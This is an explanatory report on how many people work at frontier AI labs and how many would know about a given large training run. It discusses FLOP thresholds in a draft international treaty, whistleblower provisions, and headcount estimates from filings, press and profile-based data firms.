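# How many people work at a frontier AI lab, and how many work on one training run

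## What is being counted, and why the difference matters

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are examples. They employ thousands of people, many of whom never train a model and instead sell software, negotiate contracts, build apps or keep the offices running. A much smaller group prepares and supervises any one large training run, and a group of intermediate size knows that the run is under way.

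A lab's headcount, the size of the team working on a training run, and the number of people who know about the run are different quantities, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the others. The number who know about a run matters to governments because proposals for international limits on AI training rely partly on employees to report violations, and only employees who know about a run can report it.

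### What a training run is

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, software runs a very large body of text and other data through the model, compares the model's guess at each next piece with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guess. Pretraining a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, often running for months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers then train it further, on worked examples or by rewarding good answers, until it works as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. A training run is one continuous training effort that produces one model. The runs discussed here are large pretraining runs.

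Small experiments come before all of this, because a failed idea wastes little compute on a small model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight top-end chips. Many ideas that do well at that scale fail at a larger one, so labs put the promising ones through bigger tests before using them in a full run. An engineer can spend a year on such experiments and contribute something that ends up in the final model without ever working on the run itself.

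The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and the total for a run is a simple product:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers use as a yardstick, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them running at peak for a week perform about 10^22 operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts commonly achieved training efficiency at around half of peak, so a real run would more realistically take two weeks. At that efficiency, 20,000 H100s running for 90 days perform nearly 8 × 10^25 operations, almost eight thousand times as many. Anyone who knows roughly how many chips a run uses, and for how long, can estimate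 its total the same way and should be right to within a factor of two or so.

### The limits that someone would have to report on

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty built on this measure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and regard superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to provide its code, access to its data and an estimate of total FLOP before starting, and on-site inspectors from both countries would have to agree in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval.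 The draft counts post-training as part of a training run, which this report does not, and sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

The ban would apply well below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 threshold by mid-2025. The 20,000-chip cluster from the example above would cross it in a little over a day. So an employee could almost always tell from the order of magnitude alone that a frontier-scale run was over the limit.

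Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can predict a model's abilities with confidence before training it. They call their thresholds best guesses. Scher and Thiergart also use pretraining size as a stand-in for risk in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), and warn that future agreements may have to look at post-training or at the use of finished models instead. That would change who the relevant witnesses are, since someone can know about a pretraining run without knowing about what follows it.

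Article X of the draft covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials who report violations in good faith with credible information, along with family members and close associates put at risk by the disclosure. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them, including dismissal, blacklisting and prosecution. Non-disclosure agreements would be void where they blocked a protected report. People could report through secure channels, anonymously if they wished, and member states would offer them and their families asylum. The draft does not offer them payment. It notes that rewards might add an incentive but could look like paying citizens to defect on their own countries.

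No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one was missing when they wrote. Slowing the frontier is still under discussion, however. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the necessary tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes principles for legislation.

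One reason to rely on employees to reveal covert projects is that chip tracing has gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that public information ties 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to an owner, and that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Concealing a site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but nobody could rule it out with full confidence. Reporting programmes also need no new technology, which Scher and Thiergart count in their favour, while many technical checks need years of development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections among four ways to check on AI developers, alongside audits and mechanisms in software and hardware. Scher ranks whistleblowers, together with intelligence gathering, as probably the most effective means of finding covert projects.

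All of this works only if somebody who knows is willing to speak. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A headcount can help estimate the number of accomplices, but not their loyalty.

### Who is who in a lab of 5,000

Imagine a lab that employs 5,000 people and is pretraining one large model. The numbers are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic.

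The 5,000 are its total staff, or N, which means everyone the lab employs on a stated date, excluding contractors unless a source includes them. Sixty people form the core run team, and this run is their main work for weeks or months. They settle the design, prepare and start the job, supervise it around the clock and restart it when hardware fails. Another 640 are wider contributors. The run uses their code, data, tests or hardware work, but they do not supervise it.

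The aware group, K, is everyone in the lab who knows that the run exists and roughly how large it is. It includes all 60 members of the core team and 440 of the wider contributors. The other 200 contributors maintain shared tools and don't know which run is using them. A further 500 people know about the run but haven't contributed to it. They are executives, finance staff who approved the computing bill, product managers planning a launch, and colleagues who heard about it over lunch. K is therefore 1,000, and the unaware share, 1 − K/N, is 80%.

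If an analyst treated the core team as the aware group, the unaware share would be 98.8%, and the lab would seem to have 60 potential witnesses instead of 1,000. Using all 700 contributors gives 86%, which is closer, but only because two errors partly cancel. The count includes 200 people who are unaware and omits 500 who are aware.

Published credits make this mistake easy, because they are often the only names available. Scher and colleagues start from credits to estimate how many researchers work at top AI companies. They add up the 2,708 people credited on six models, then allow for companies that publish no such list. That is reasonable for their purpose of judging how many specialists governments might have to keep track of. As an estimate of who knew about a run, it would include some people who didn't know and miss others who did.

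### Knowing about a run, and knowing enough

"Knowing" also needs pinning down. An employee of the invented lab might stand at any of four levels.

| Level | What the employee knows or has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | A run is under way | A recruiter hears that the next big model is training |
| 2. Size | Roughly how large it is | A scheduler sees 20,000 chips reserved for three months |
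| 3. Breach | The run breaks a rule | A lawyer knows that the lab never obtained approval |
| 4. Evidence | Proof that would convince an outsider | A supervisor has access to the run's logs |

The aware group is everyone who has reached level 2, and counts of the group use that level unless labelled otherwise. Knowing only that a training run exists is not enough to qualify, because a frontier lab is nearly always training something, and an inspector can't act on a rumour that it is.

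Counting only people who know of a breach would be too strict, because that knowledge depends on facts that a verifier can supply. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee who suspects nothing may still hold information that contradicts what the lab has declared. They propose letting employees read the relevant declarations in private. In a low-tech version, the employee sits at a supervised computer while representatives of the lab and the verifier stay in the room but cannot see the screen. If the scheduler in the table read a declaration that listed 500 chips, they would go from knowing the run's size to knowing of a breach in a minute.

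A report doesn't need proof, though proof helps. The draft treaty requires credible information, and it provides for challenge inspections that could produce evidence to support a tip. Inspectors would get access to the suspected site within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either government could block a search of its own lab. A report with documents would be harder to dismiss.

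Past cases offer some support for setting the bar at size. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases running from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were employees of the organisation at fault. At least 90% also had what Beri and Baker call complete knowledge, meaning they knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. They might know that a mass fraud was going on, for example, but not the exact sum. Rough knowledge of scale was evidently enough for people to act on. But they also understood that something was wrong, which puts most of them at level 3. The sample also contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how many colleagues knew just as much and kept quiet. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people who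 are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. Someone who knows a run's size and little else would likely be in that position.

### Hidden from the staff, or hidden by them

A covert run is a training run that a lab should have declared to outside parties but hid from them. Under this definition, everyone inside the lab might know about the run, or only a few people might.

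A lab's leaders might hide the run from their own staff by compartmentalising, which means limiting knowledge of a project to the people who need it for their work. K would then shrink from 1,000 toward the size of the core team, but it could not reach zero. Baker and colleagues list who would have information about an undeclared run in a known data centre: the researchers and engineers doing the work, those whose legitimate project serves as cover for it, the officials who ordered it, and the staff who manage the computing cluster. A secret data centre adds builders, guards, suppliers of chips and power, and people in finance and procurement. Many of these potential witnesses would work for other companies, so no lab's headcount includes them.

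Alternatively, the staff know and the outside world does not. K stays at 1,000, and secrecy depends on all of them staying silent, whether out of loyalty, fear or indifference. K does not measure how likely they are to do so. A treaty would need different remedies for the two situations, because asylum and anonymous channels help only people who already know something, not the 4,000 who don't.

In an awkward middle case, the leaders could run the project openly, tell everyone that it has approval, and file a false declaration. A thousand employees would then know the run's size, while perhaps a dozen knew that it broke a rule. The leaders would not have to rely on the other employees' loyalty, because those employees would not know there was a secret to keep. The private reading of declarations would help most in this case. Anyone who knew the run's size could catch the lie, so the number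 of people who could do so is K at the level of size.

These counts apply to publicly known labs. Scher treats established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek separately from covert state projects, which may use secret data centres and which inspectors may not know exist. A government starting such a project could choose and vet its staff from the first day, so a commercial lab's headcount would be a weak guide to how many people the project admitted.

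## Company-wide staff at the five developers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. This is the most reliable of the five totals because the company reported it in a formal filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and reportedly planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Google DeepMind probably has around 6,000. Meta's AI division had just under 3,000 in late 2025, out of about 79,000 across the company. xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, probably has a few thousand, but this is the least certain of the five figures.

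Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone companies, so their totals include everyone on the payroll. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's division are part of much larger businesses, so their totals depend on which employees are counted as lab staff.

### Anthropic

The 5,300 figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The regulator does not vouch for the filing's accuracy, and Anthropic may still amend this preliminary version. But investors can sue over material false statements in a registration statement, so a company has good reason to count carefully. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic's reported headcount grew about 5.6-fold in 21 months, from roughly 940 at the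 end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had grown from 300 people to 800, and then to 900 or 950. Anthropic later reported a similar figure in its filing, roughly 940 at the end of December.

A press figure from 2026 fits less well. Palazzolo, a reporter who compiles organisation charts of AI companies, put Anthropic at around 3,000 staff in a chart last updated on 18 May. If that was correct on 18 May, Anthropic added about 30 people a week from the end of 2024 until that date, then about 120 a week until the end of September. Hiring may have sped up that much, but it seems at least as likely that the 3,000 figure was already some months old when the chart was updated.

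A company's finances are an unreliable basis for estimating its headcount, because revenue per employee can change quickly. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives Anthropic's revenue per employee as $6.6 million, slightly below that of the chipmaker Nvidia. With 5,300 employees, that implies about $35 billion of revenue over twelve months. A year earlier the ratio was $1.4 million. An analyst who divided the new revenue by the old ratio would have estimated 25,000 employees.

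Spending on pay is also a poor guide to headcount. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses reached $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times the figure for the first half of 2025. Anthropic linked the growth in headcount to a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay and a $510 million rise in cash pay. Most of the increase was in stock, whose cost depends on the company's valuation as well as on how many people receive it.

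### OpenAI

No comparable filing is available for OpenAI. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year.

The usual figure for OpenAI's headcount comes from a Financial Times report in March, which relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. According to the report, OpenAI meant to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). OpenAI did not immediately comment. Many outlets repeated the numbers without adding evidence. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (Reuters, carried by Republic World, *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*).

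Four months later The Information, a technology news site, still put OpenAI at roughly 4,500 people, in an organisation chart last updated on 16 July. If OpenAI had been growing steadily toward its target, it would have added about 86 people a week and reached about 5,900 by that date. OpenAI may have hardly begun to grow, but it is more likely that nobody updated the total when the names on the chart changed, because Palazzolo also compiled the Anthropic chart, where the total also looks low beside the later filing.

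On the same steady path, OpenAI would have had about 6,900 people at the end of September. If it fell well short of its plan, it might have had 5,000. Anthropic's 5,300 is between these estimates, so it is unclear which company was larger that autumn. The evidence on OpenAI supports only a range of 4,500 to 8,000 for late 2026, and the true number is probably not at either end.

### Google DeepMind

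Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California. Press reports in 2025 put the combined division at around 6,000 people. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about 190,000 employees across the whole group at the end of 2025, but it does not publish a separate figure for the lab.

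DeepMind's British company states its average number of employees in its accounts, as UK law requires of most companies. The figure covers only that company's employees, and many of the division's researchers work in California for other Google companies. Press coverage of a union drive in 2025 put DeepMind's UK staff at about 2,000, or a third of the division.

Published accounts can understate a growing company's current headcount. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people during 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London and had leased an office with room for 544. These numbers can all be right. When a company is growing, its average headcount over twelve months is lower than its year-end headcount, so a company that grows steadily from 60 people to 160 reports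 110. Companies also publish their accounts many months after the year they cover.

Legal entity names cause similar problems in commercial databases. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists 464 people at that entity as of December 2025, about a tenth of the headcount the press reported for OpenAI three months later.

### Meta

Three groups at Meta could count as "the lab". The largest is the whole company, which reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025. Most of them work on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, advertising and headsets.

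Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 to bring its AI work together. The division includes long-term research, AI products and infrastructure as well as model building. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs there, and the press reported that just under 3,000 staff remained.

TBD Lab, a unit within the division, builds the largest models. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described it in September 2025 as a few dozen researchers and engineers. The October cuts did not affect it.

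The division is the closest equivalent to Anthropic or OpenAI as a whole, so 3,000 is the best figure for Meta's total staff. That figure is more than a year old, and Meta has reorganised its AI teams often enough that the current number could be quite different.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with a team of about a dozen. In March 2025 it merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX acquired the combined company. SpaceX's headcount now includes people who build rockets, run the Starlink satellite network, moderate X and train AI models. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing covers the merged business, so a company-wide total from it would be a poor guide to how many people develop the models.

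In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 data annotators, who write and grade training examples, and kept about 1,000. Adding engineers, researchers and data-centre staff suggests a total of at least 1,500 and perhaps several thousand. This estimate is inferred from reports more than a year old, and the merger may have moved staff into or out of xAI.

xAI's headcount also looks larger relative to its rivals' because it includes annotators. Other developers buy much of their annotation work from outside firms, whose workers don't count towards the developers' headcounts.

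### The totals side by side

| Developer | Latest total | Date | Basis | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Company filing, reported by EconoTimes | All employees |
| OpenAI | About 4,500, with a plan for 8,000 | March 2026; plan for end of 2026 | Two unnamed people, reported by Tetley | The whole company |
| Google DeepMind | Around 6,000 | 2025 | Press reports | One division of Google, in several countries |
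| Meta | Just under 3,000 | October 2025 | Press reports | Meta Superintelligence Labs only |
| xAI | A few thousand | 2026 | Inference from 2025 reports | The AI business, without X's or SpaceX's other staff |

Adding up the column gives roughly 20,000 people. The sum mixes dates a year apart and could easily be off by several thousand.

### Growth since 2023

Three years ago these were small organisations. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* in 2023 that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 at the start of the year to 300. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, then had 275, nearly as many as Anthropic.

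| | Early 2023 | Later in 2023 | End of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | no figure | about 4,500 (March) |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | about 940 | about 5,300 (September) |

OpenAI's staff grew almost sixfold between the 2023 total and March 2026, and Anthropic's grew nearly eighteenfold between its 2023 total and September 2026. Anthropic's growth rate has fallen slightly, from more than tripling in both 2023 and 2024 to growing about 2.7 times a year since. But the number of people added has risen, from about 200 in 2023 to 640 in 2024 and more than 4,300 in the next 21 months. By the end of September 2026, more than four in five Anthropic employees had worked there for less than two years.

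Growth at the other three is harder to measure because their parent companies kept changing which teams belonged to them. Google moved more of its model-building teams into Google DeepMind in April 2024 and the Gemini app team in October. These transfers increased the lab's headcount without Google hiring anyone. Meta created its division in 2025 and staffed it largely with existing employees. Meta as a whole grew by only 17% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

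### What the new staff do

For a covert training run, it matters a great deal whether a lab hires researchers or salespeople. A lab can double its sales force without adding anyone to the team that trains its models, and each new salesperson would increase the share of employees who don't know about the run.

None of the totals above is broken down by job. The March report on OpenAI said most of the 3,500 new people would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, but did not give a number for each. It also mentioned specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who would help business customers get more out of OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's senior appointments also suggest a focus on business customers. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, describes a push to sell to large companies, with recruits including the marketing chief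 of the software firm ServiceNow and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes. However, one of the five is a prominent AI researcher from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and five senior appointments are weak evidence of which jobs thousands of new staff will do.

The British accounts are closer to a measurement. They cover OpenAI's UK subsidiary, which does both commercial work and research and development (R&D). Ingham's figures show that its R&D costs rose from £48.2 million in 2024 to £117.8 million in 2025, a factor of 2.4, while its administrative expenses, which include staff costs, rose from £64.6 million to £264.1 million, a factor of 4.1. So the rest of the business seems to have grown faster than research. But these figures are for spending rather than headcount, they cover only one small office, and £168 million of the 2025 staff costs was share awards, which may have gone to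 a few people.

Anthropic seems to have a similar need for commercial staff. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay it at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. Customers that large usually expect account managers, support engineers and lawyers who negotiate contracts. But nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's online marketplaces. Those companies presumably handle some of the selling, so Anthropic may need fewer salespeople than its revenue implies.

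Commercial and support jobs probably account for a large part of the recent growth at both companies, but it is unclear whether they account for most of it.

### Where a lab ends

Anthropic's total of 5,300 includes its recruiters, accountants, lawyers and sales staff, whereas Google DeepMind, with 6,000 people, can rely on Google for much of that work. Google Cloud sells the Gemini models to businesses, and other Google teams design the chips and run the data centres. A fair comparison would add those people to Google DeepMind's total or remove their equivalents from Anthropic's, and either change would show that Google DeepMind is clearly the larger research organisation.

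The choice greatly affects the share of staff who don't know about a run. Suppose 1,000 people know about the run, as in the invented lab of 5,000, and all of them work in the division that trains the model.

| Total staff used | N | Unaware share if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3,000 | 67% |
| All of Meta | 79,000 | 99% |
| Google DeepMind | 6,000 | 83% |
| All of Alphabet | 190,000 | 99.5% |

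The division is a better denominator than the parent company. The number of potential witnesses is the same in every row, and using the parent company only adds tens of thousands of people, such as advertising staff, who had little chance of learning about the run.

But it leaves out some people who matter. A Google engineer who keeps a data centre running may see a very large job occupy the chips for three months and know its size better than most Google DeepMind staff. Counting that engineer in K but not in N would distort the fraction, and in an extreme case K could exceed N. The cleaner method is to calculate the share for the lab alone and separately count knowledgeable people elsewhere in the parent company.

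Stand-alone labs have the same problem, except that the people concerned work for other companies. Anthropic rents computing power from suppliers including SpaceX, which owns xAI. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX may reach $3.1 billion a month and total up to $120.5 billion through 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic used those chips for a training run, some of the people best placed to notice the run's size would work for a competitor and have less reason than Anthropic's own staff to keep it secret.

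## What online profiles show about lab staff

Filings and press reports give a lab's total staff but seldom show what those people do. Several data firms sell estimates of both, built mainly from profiles that people post on LinkedIn and similar sites. For Anthropic in mid-2026, one estimate was probably within 15% of the true total. For OpenAI, published estimates range from 464 to 10,021, while the reported total is 4,500. None of these estimates can show who works on a particular training run.

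### From profiles to a headcount

Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data to investors and researchers, has published a detailed account of how it compiles this data. It starts by collecting public profiles. WRDS, a business-school data service, gives their number as more than 1.1 billion in its catalogue entry *Revelio Labs*. A typical profile lists a person's jobs, with the employer, title, place and dates for each.

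Software then removes fake accounts and merges duplicates. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) lists some signs of a fake account, such as too few connections for someone senior or digits in a name. The software finds duplicates by comparing names, education and work histories.

People write an employer's name in different ways ("Bank of America" or "BofA"), so the software next links every version to one company record. It also links subsidiaries to their parent companies. By default, a parent's total includes its subsidiaries, according to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*.

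Some people matched to a company have already left, because many are slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff. Revelio compares old snapshots of a workforce with later ones to learn how many moves went unreported at first, then adjusts recent months by a similar amount.

The software sorts people into occupations by grouping job titles that involve similar activities. If a title is vague, it estimates the occupation from the person's skills, earlier jobs and connections. Someone listed only as "manager" may count as a technical manager if they used to develop software and are connected to many technical staff.

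The last step allows for employees who have no profile:

estimated staff = matched current profiles ÷ assumed coverage

Coverage is the share of employees who have a profile. In Revelio's example, 90% of American engineers and 25% of German nurses have one, so each engineer found counts as 1.1 people and each nurse as four. The firm also applies a multiplier to each company, which it derives by comparing its counts with outside figures, such as those in public companies' annual filings.

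Suppose 1,000 profiles list a lab as the employer. Forty are fakes or duplicates and 60 belong to people who have left, so 900 remain. If 90% of the lab's staff have such profiles, the estimate is 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000 staff. Leaving in the 100 bad profiles would raise the estimate to 1,111. Removing them but assuming that only 60% of staff have profiles would raise it to 1,500.

### The conflicting counts for OpenAI

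Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives the highest count, 10,021 people for June 2026. The foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Revelio lists 464 people for OpenAI OpCo, an operating company in the same group. Unify, which sells data to sales teams, gives a count of 2,659 in *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026).

Two counts from 2025 help explain the gaps. Clay, another sales-data firm, counts 5,527 people in *OpenAI* (2025). Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, recorded 6,500 people on LinkedIn while testing a way to find machine-learning researchers.

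| Source | Date | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs, "OpenAI Foundation" | June 2026 | 10,021 |
| Unify | April 2026 | 2,659 |
| Press report | March 2026 | about 4,500 |
| Revelio Labs, "OpenAI OpCo" | December 2025 | 464 |
| LinkedIn, recorded by Schons and colleagues | August 2025 | 6,500 |
| Clay | June 2025 | 5,527 |

None of the firms explains why its number differs from the others, so what follows is inference.

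Unify's figure is probably old. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) gave the same total nine months earlier. Both versions also list 5,012 employees in New York, nearly twice the total they give for the whole company.

Revelio Labs counts 467 people at OpenAI's operating company, OpCo, in 2023 and 463 in 2025. OpenAI grew several times over in that period, so the count can't be tracking its real workforce. This looks like a name-matching problem, since few employees are likely to list the operating company's legal name on their profiles.

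The 10,021 figure is harder to explain. If OpenAI had grown steadily toward its year-end target of 8,000, it would have had about 5,700 people at the end of June. That leaves more than 4,000 people unexplained.

Most of the surplus was probably in the profiles themselves, before Revelio scaled up for missing ones. Even if all 5,700 employees had profiles, Revelio would have had to assume 57% coverage to reach 10,021, far below the 90% in its engineering example. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2025, 6,413, is also almost the same as the 6,500 that Schons and colleagues found on LinkedIn.

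Some of these people may be contractors. Revelio Labs' headcounts include contingent workers, whom companies leave out of their annual reports, according to its *FAQs*. Someone who grades ChatGPT's answers for an outside firm might well list OpenAI as their employer. Acquisitions may also raise the count, because Revelio includes an acquired company's staff in the buyer's total, even for the years before the purchase.

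Others may never have worked for OpenAI. People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy* argues that well-known companies attract low-quality profiles. In July 2024, LinkedIn listed 839 people at Anthropic, and about 120 of those profiles had missing or largely irrelevant information. Name matching can cause much larger errors. LinkedIn listed 3,962 people at Railway, a software company with about 30 employees, because it had matched thousands of Indian railway workers to the company.

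People Data Labs sells a competing product and chose its own examples. It counted 483 employees at Anthropic, but removing 120 bad profiles from 839 leaves about 720. Its filters must have dropped more than 200 other profiles, some of which may have belonged to real employees.

Stray profiles from abroad can't explain the whole surplus at OpenAI either. Revelio places 7,457 of the 10,021 profiles in North America, already well above any plausible worldwide headcount for the company.

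### A test against Anthropic's filing

Anthropic offers a better test because it has filed a total of about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives the closest profile-based estimate, 4,747 for June, three months earlier.

Revelio's count is for the end of June and Anthropic's filed total is for September, but there are two simple ways to compare them. Revelio's count rose by 747 in the second quarter, and another rise of that size would have brought it to about 5,500 in September, 4% above the filed total. Steady percentage growth between the totals Anthropic reported for the end of 2024 and September 2026 implies about 4,100 people at the end of June, and Revelio's count is 15% above that. Revelio's count is somewhat high in both comparisons, but close enough to be useful.

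The same source did much worse when the labs were smaller.

| Lab and date | Reported staff | Revelio Labs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2023 | 300 | 729 | about 430 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 940 | 1,341 | about 400 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | about 4,100 (interpolated) | 4,747 | about 600 |
| OpenAI, late 2023 | 770 | 3,124 | about 2,350 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 4,500 | 8,532 | about 4,000 |

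Anthropic's staff grew nearly fourteenfold over this period while the surplus hardly changed. This would be expected if the surplus consisted of a fairly stable group of contractors and mistaken profiles. OpenAI's surplus was much larger from the start, possibly because ChatGPT had already made the company famous by 2023.

Revelio's surplus over press figures may look bigger than it is because press figures can be outdated, a problem that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, also warns about. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025) still put the company at "more than 3,000" employees in late November 2025, less than four months before the report of 4,500.

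A wider check gives moderate support to Revelio's data. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) used the data to study how an AI coding tool affected hiring at 5,414 companies. For those that filed annual reports, the researchers compared Revelio's headcounts with the reported ones on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.756 for workforce size and 0.576 for its year-to-year change (1 would be a perfect correlation).

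But correlation can't detect a consistent overcount, since a database that doubled every company's staff would still have a correlation of 1. The test is also partly circular, because Revelio uses annual filings to set its multipliers. It has no such filing for a private company like OpenAI, so its errors there could easily be larger.

Raymond and Dillon also had a person check 100 of the matches Revelio's software had made between company names and records. The software picked the right company in 83 cases and the wrong one in 16, and in one case it should not have made a match. Anyone looking up a lab in a commercial database should first check which legal entity the record covers.

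### The share in research and engineering

Revelio divides each lab's staff into three groups.

| | Engineering | Sales and marketing | Finance and operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31.0% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| Anthropic | 29.1% | 36.3% | 34.5% |

Revelio has no group for research, and its public figures don't show which groups it put researchers in. It puts 1,637 people at Anthropic in finance and operations, more than in engineering. That seems too many for a company whose main work is developing AI models, so the group probably includes some researchers and technical staff with vague titles.

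Unify's older figures for OpenAI put 1,480 of 2,659 people, or 56%, in engineering, a very different share from Revelio's. The surplus of profiles over actual employees could explain much of the difference. If Revelio's 3,104 OpenAI engineers are all real but the company had only 5,700 employees, engineers made up 54% of the staff. OpenAI may also have hired salespeople faster than engineers after Unify collected its data.

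Staff counts also depend on which job categories are included. Raymond and Dillon compared Revelio's counts with each company's number of licences for GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. The typical company had 2.4 licences for every person Revelio classed as a software engineer. When they added related technical jobs, such as data analysis and systems engineering, the ratio fell to 0.9. A narrow definition of "engineer" can leave out more than half of the people who work with a company's code.

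Schons and colleagues looked for a smaller group, people able to design and train models from scratch. They were mainly interested in IT consultancies and used AI labs to check their method. Two reviewers rated 585 profiles by hand. The researchers used those ratings to test keyword searches and language models, then combined the best of them in a statistical model. Where they had full profiles, they used three language models to assess them, but for Anthropic and Meta they had only keyword counts.

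| Lab | Staff on LinkedIn, August 2025 | Profiles flagged | Flagged share | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 1,285–1,803 | 20–28% | 237 |
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 397–845 | 6–13% | 96 |
| xAI | 3,000 | 69–223 | 2–7% | 31 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 76–276 (keywords) | 4–14% | 9 |
| Meta | 70,000 | 2,100–8,800 (keywords) | 3–13% | 27 |

The final estimates are far too low, and Schons and colleagues themselves call the one for Anthropic implausible. Their statistical model starts from the assumption that about 1% of staff qualify at a company with 1,000 to 10,000 people, and 0.1% at a larger one. These assumptions are reasonable for a consultancy but not for a frontier lab, where they pull the estimates down sharply.

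The flagged profiles are more informative, though the percentages are rough because the full profiles and the LinkedIn totals came from different suppliers. The flagged profiles also leave out people a large training run needs, because the instructions to the language models excluded specialists who make code run efficiently on AI chips, unless they also designed models.

LinkedIn's total for Google DeepMind is 6,500, close to the 6,000 in press reports, and its total for xAI is 3,000, which supports the estimate of a few thousand.

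Job advertisements suggest that technical staff are a shrinking share of lab employees. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that openings for go-to-market roles, which involve selling products and supporting customers, had increased quickly. But advertisements only show whom a lab wants to hire, so the makeup of its current staff may differ.

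In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether labs can make up for limited computing power with more research labour. They compiled yearly figures through 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Their staff numbers come from PitchBook, a financial database, and are company totals, so they don't show how many employees work in research.

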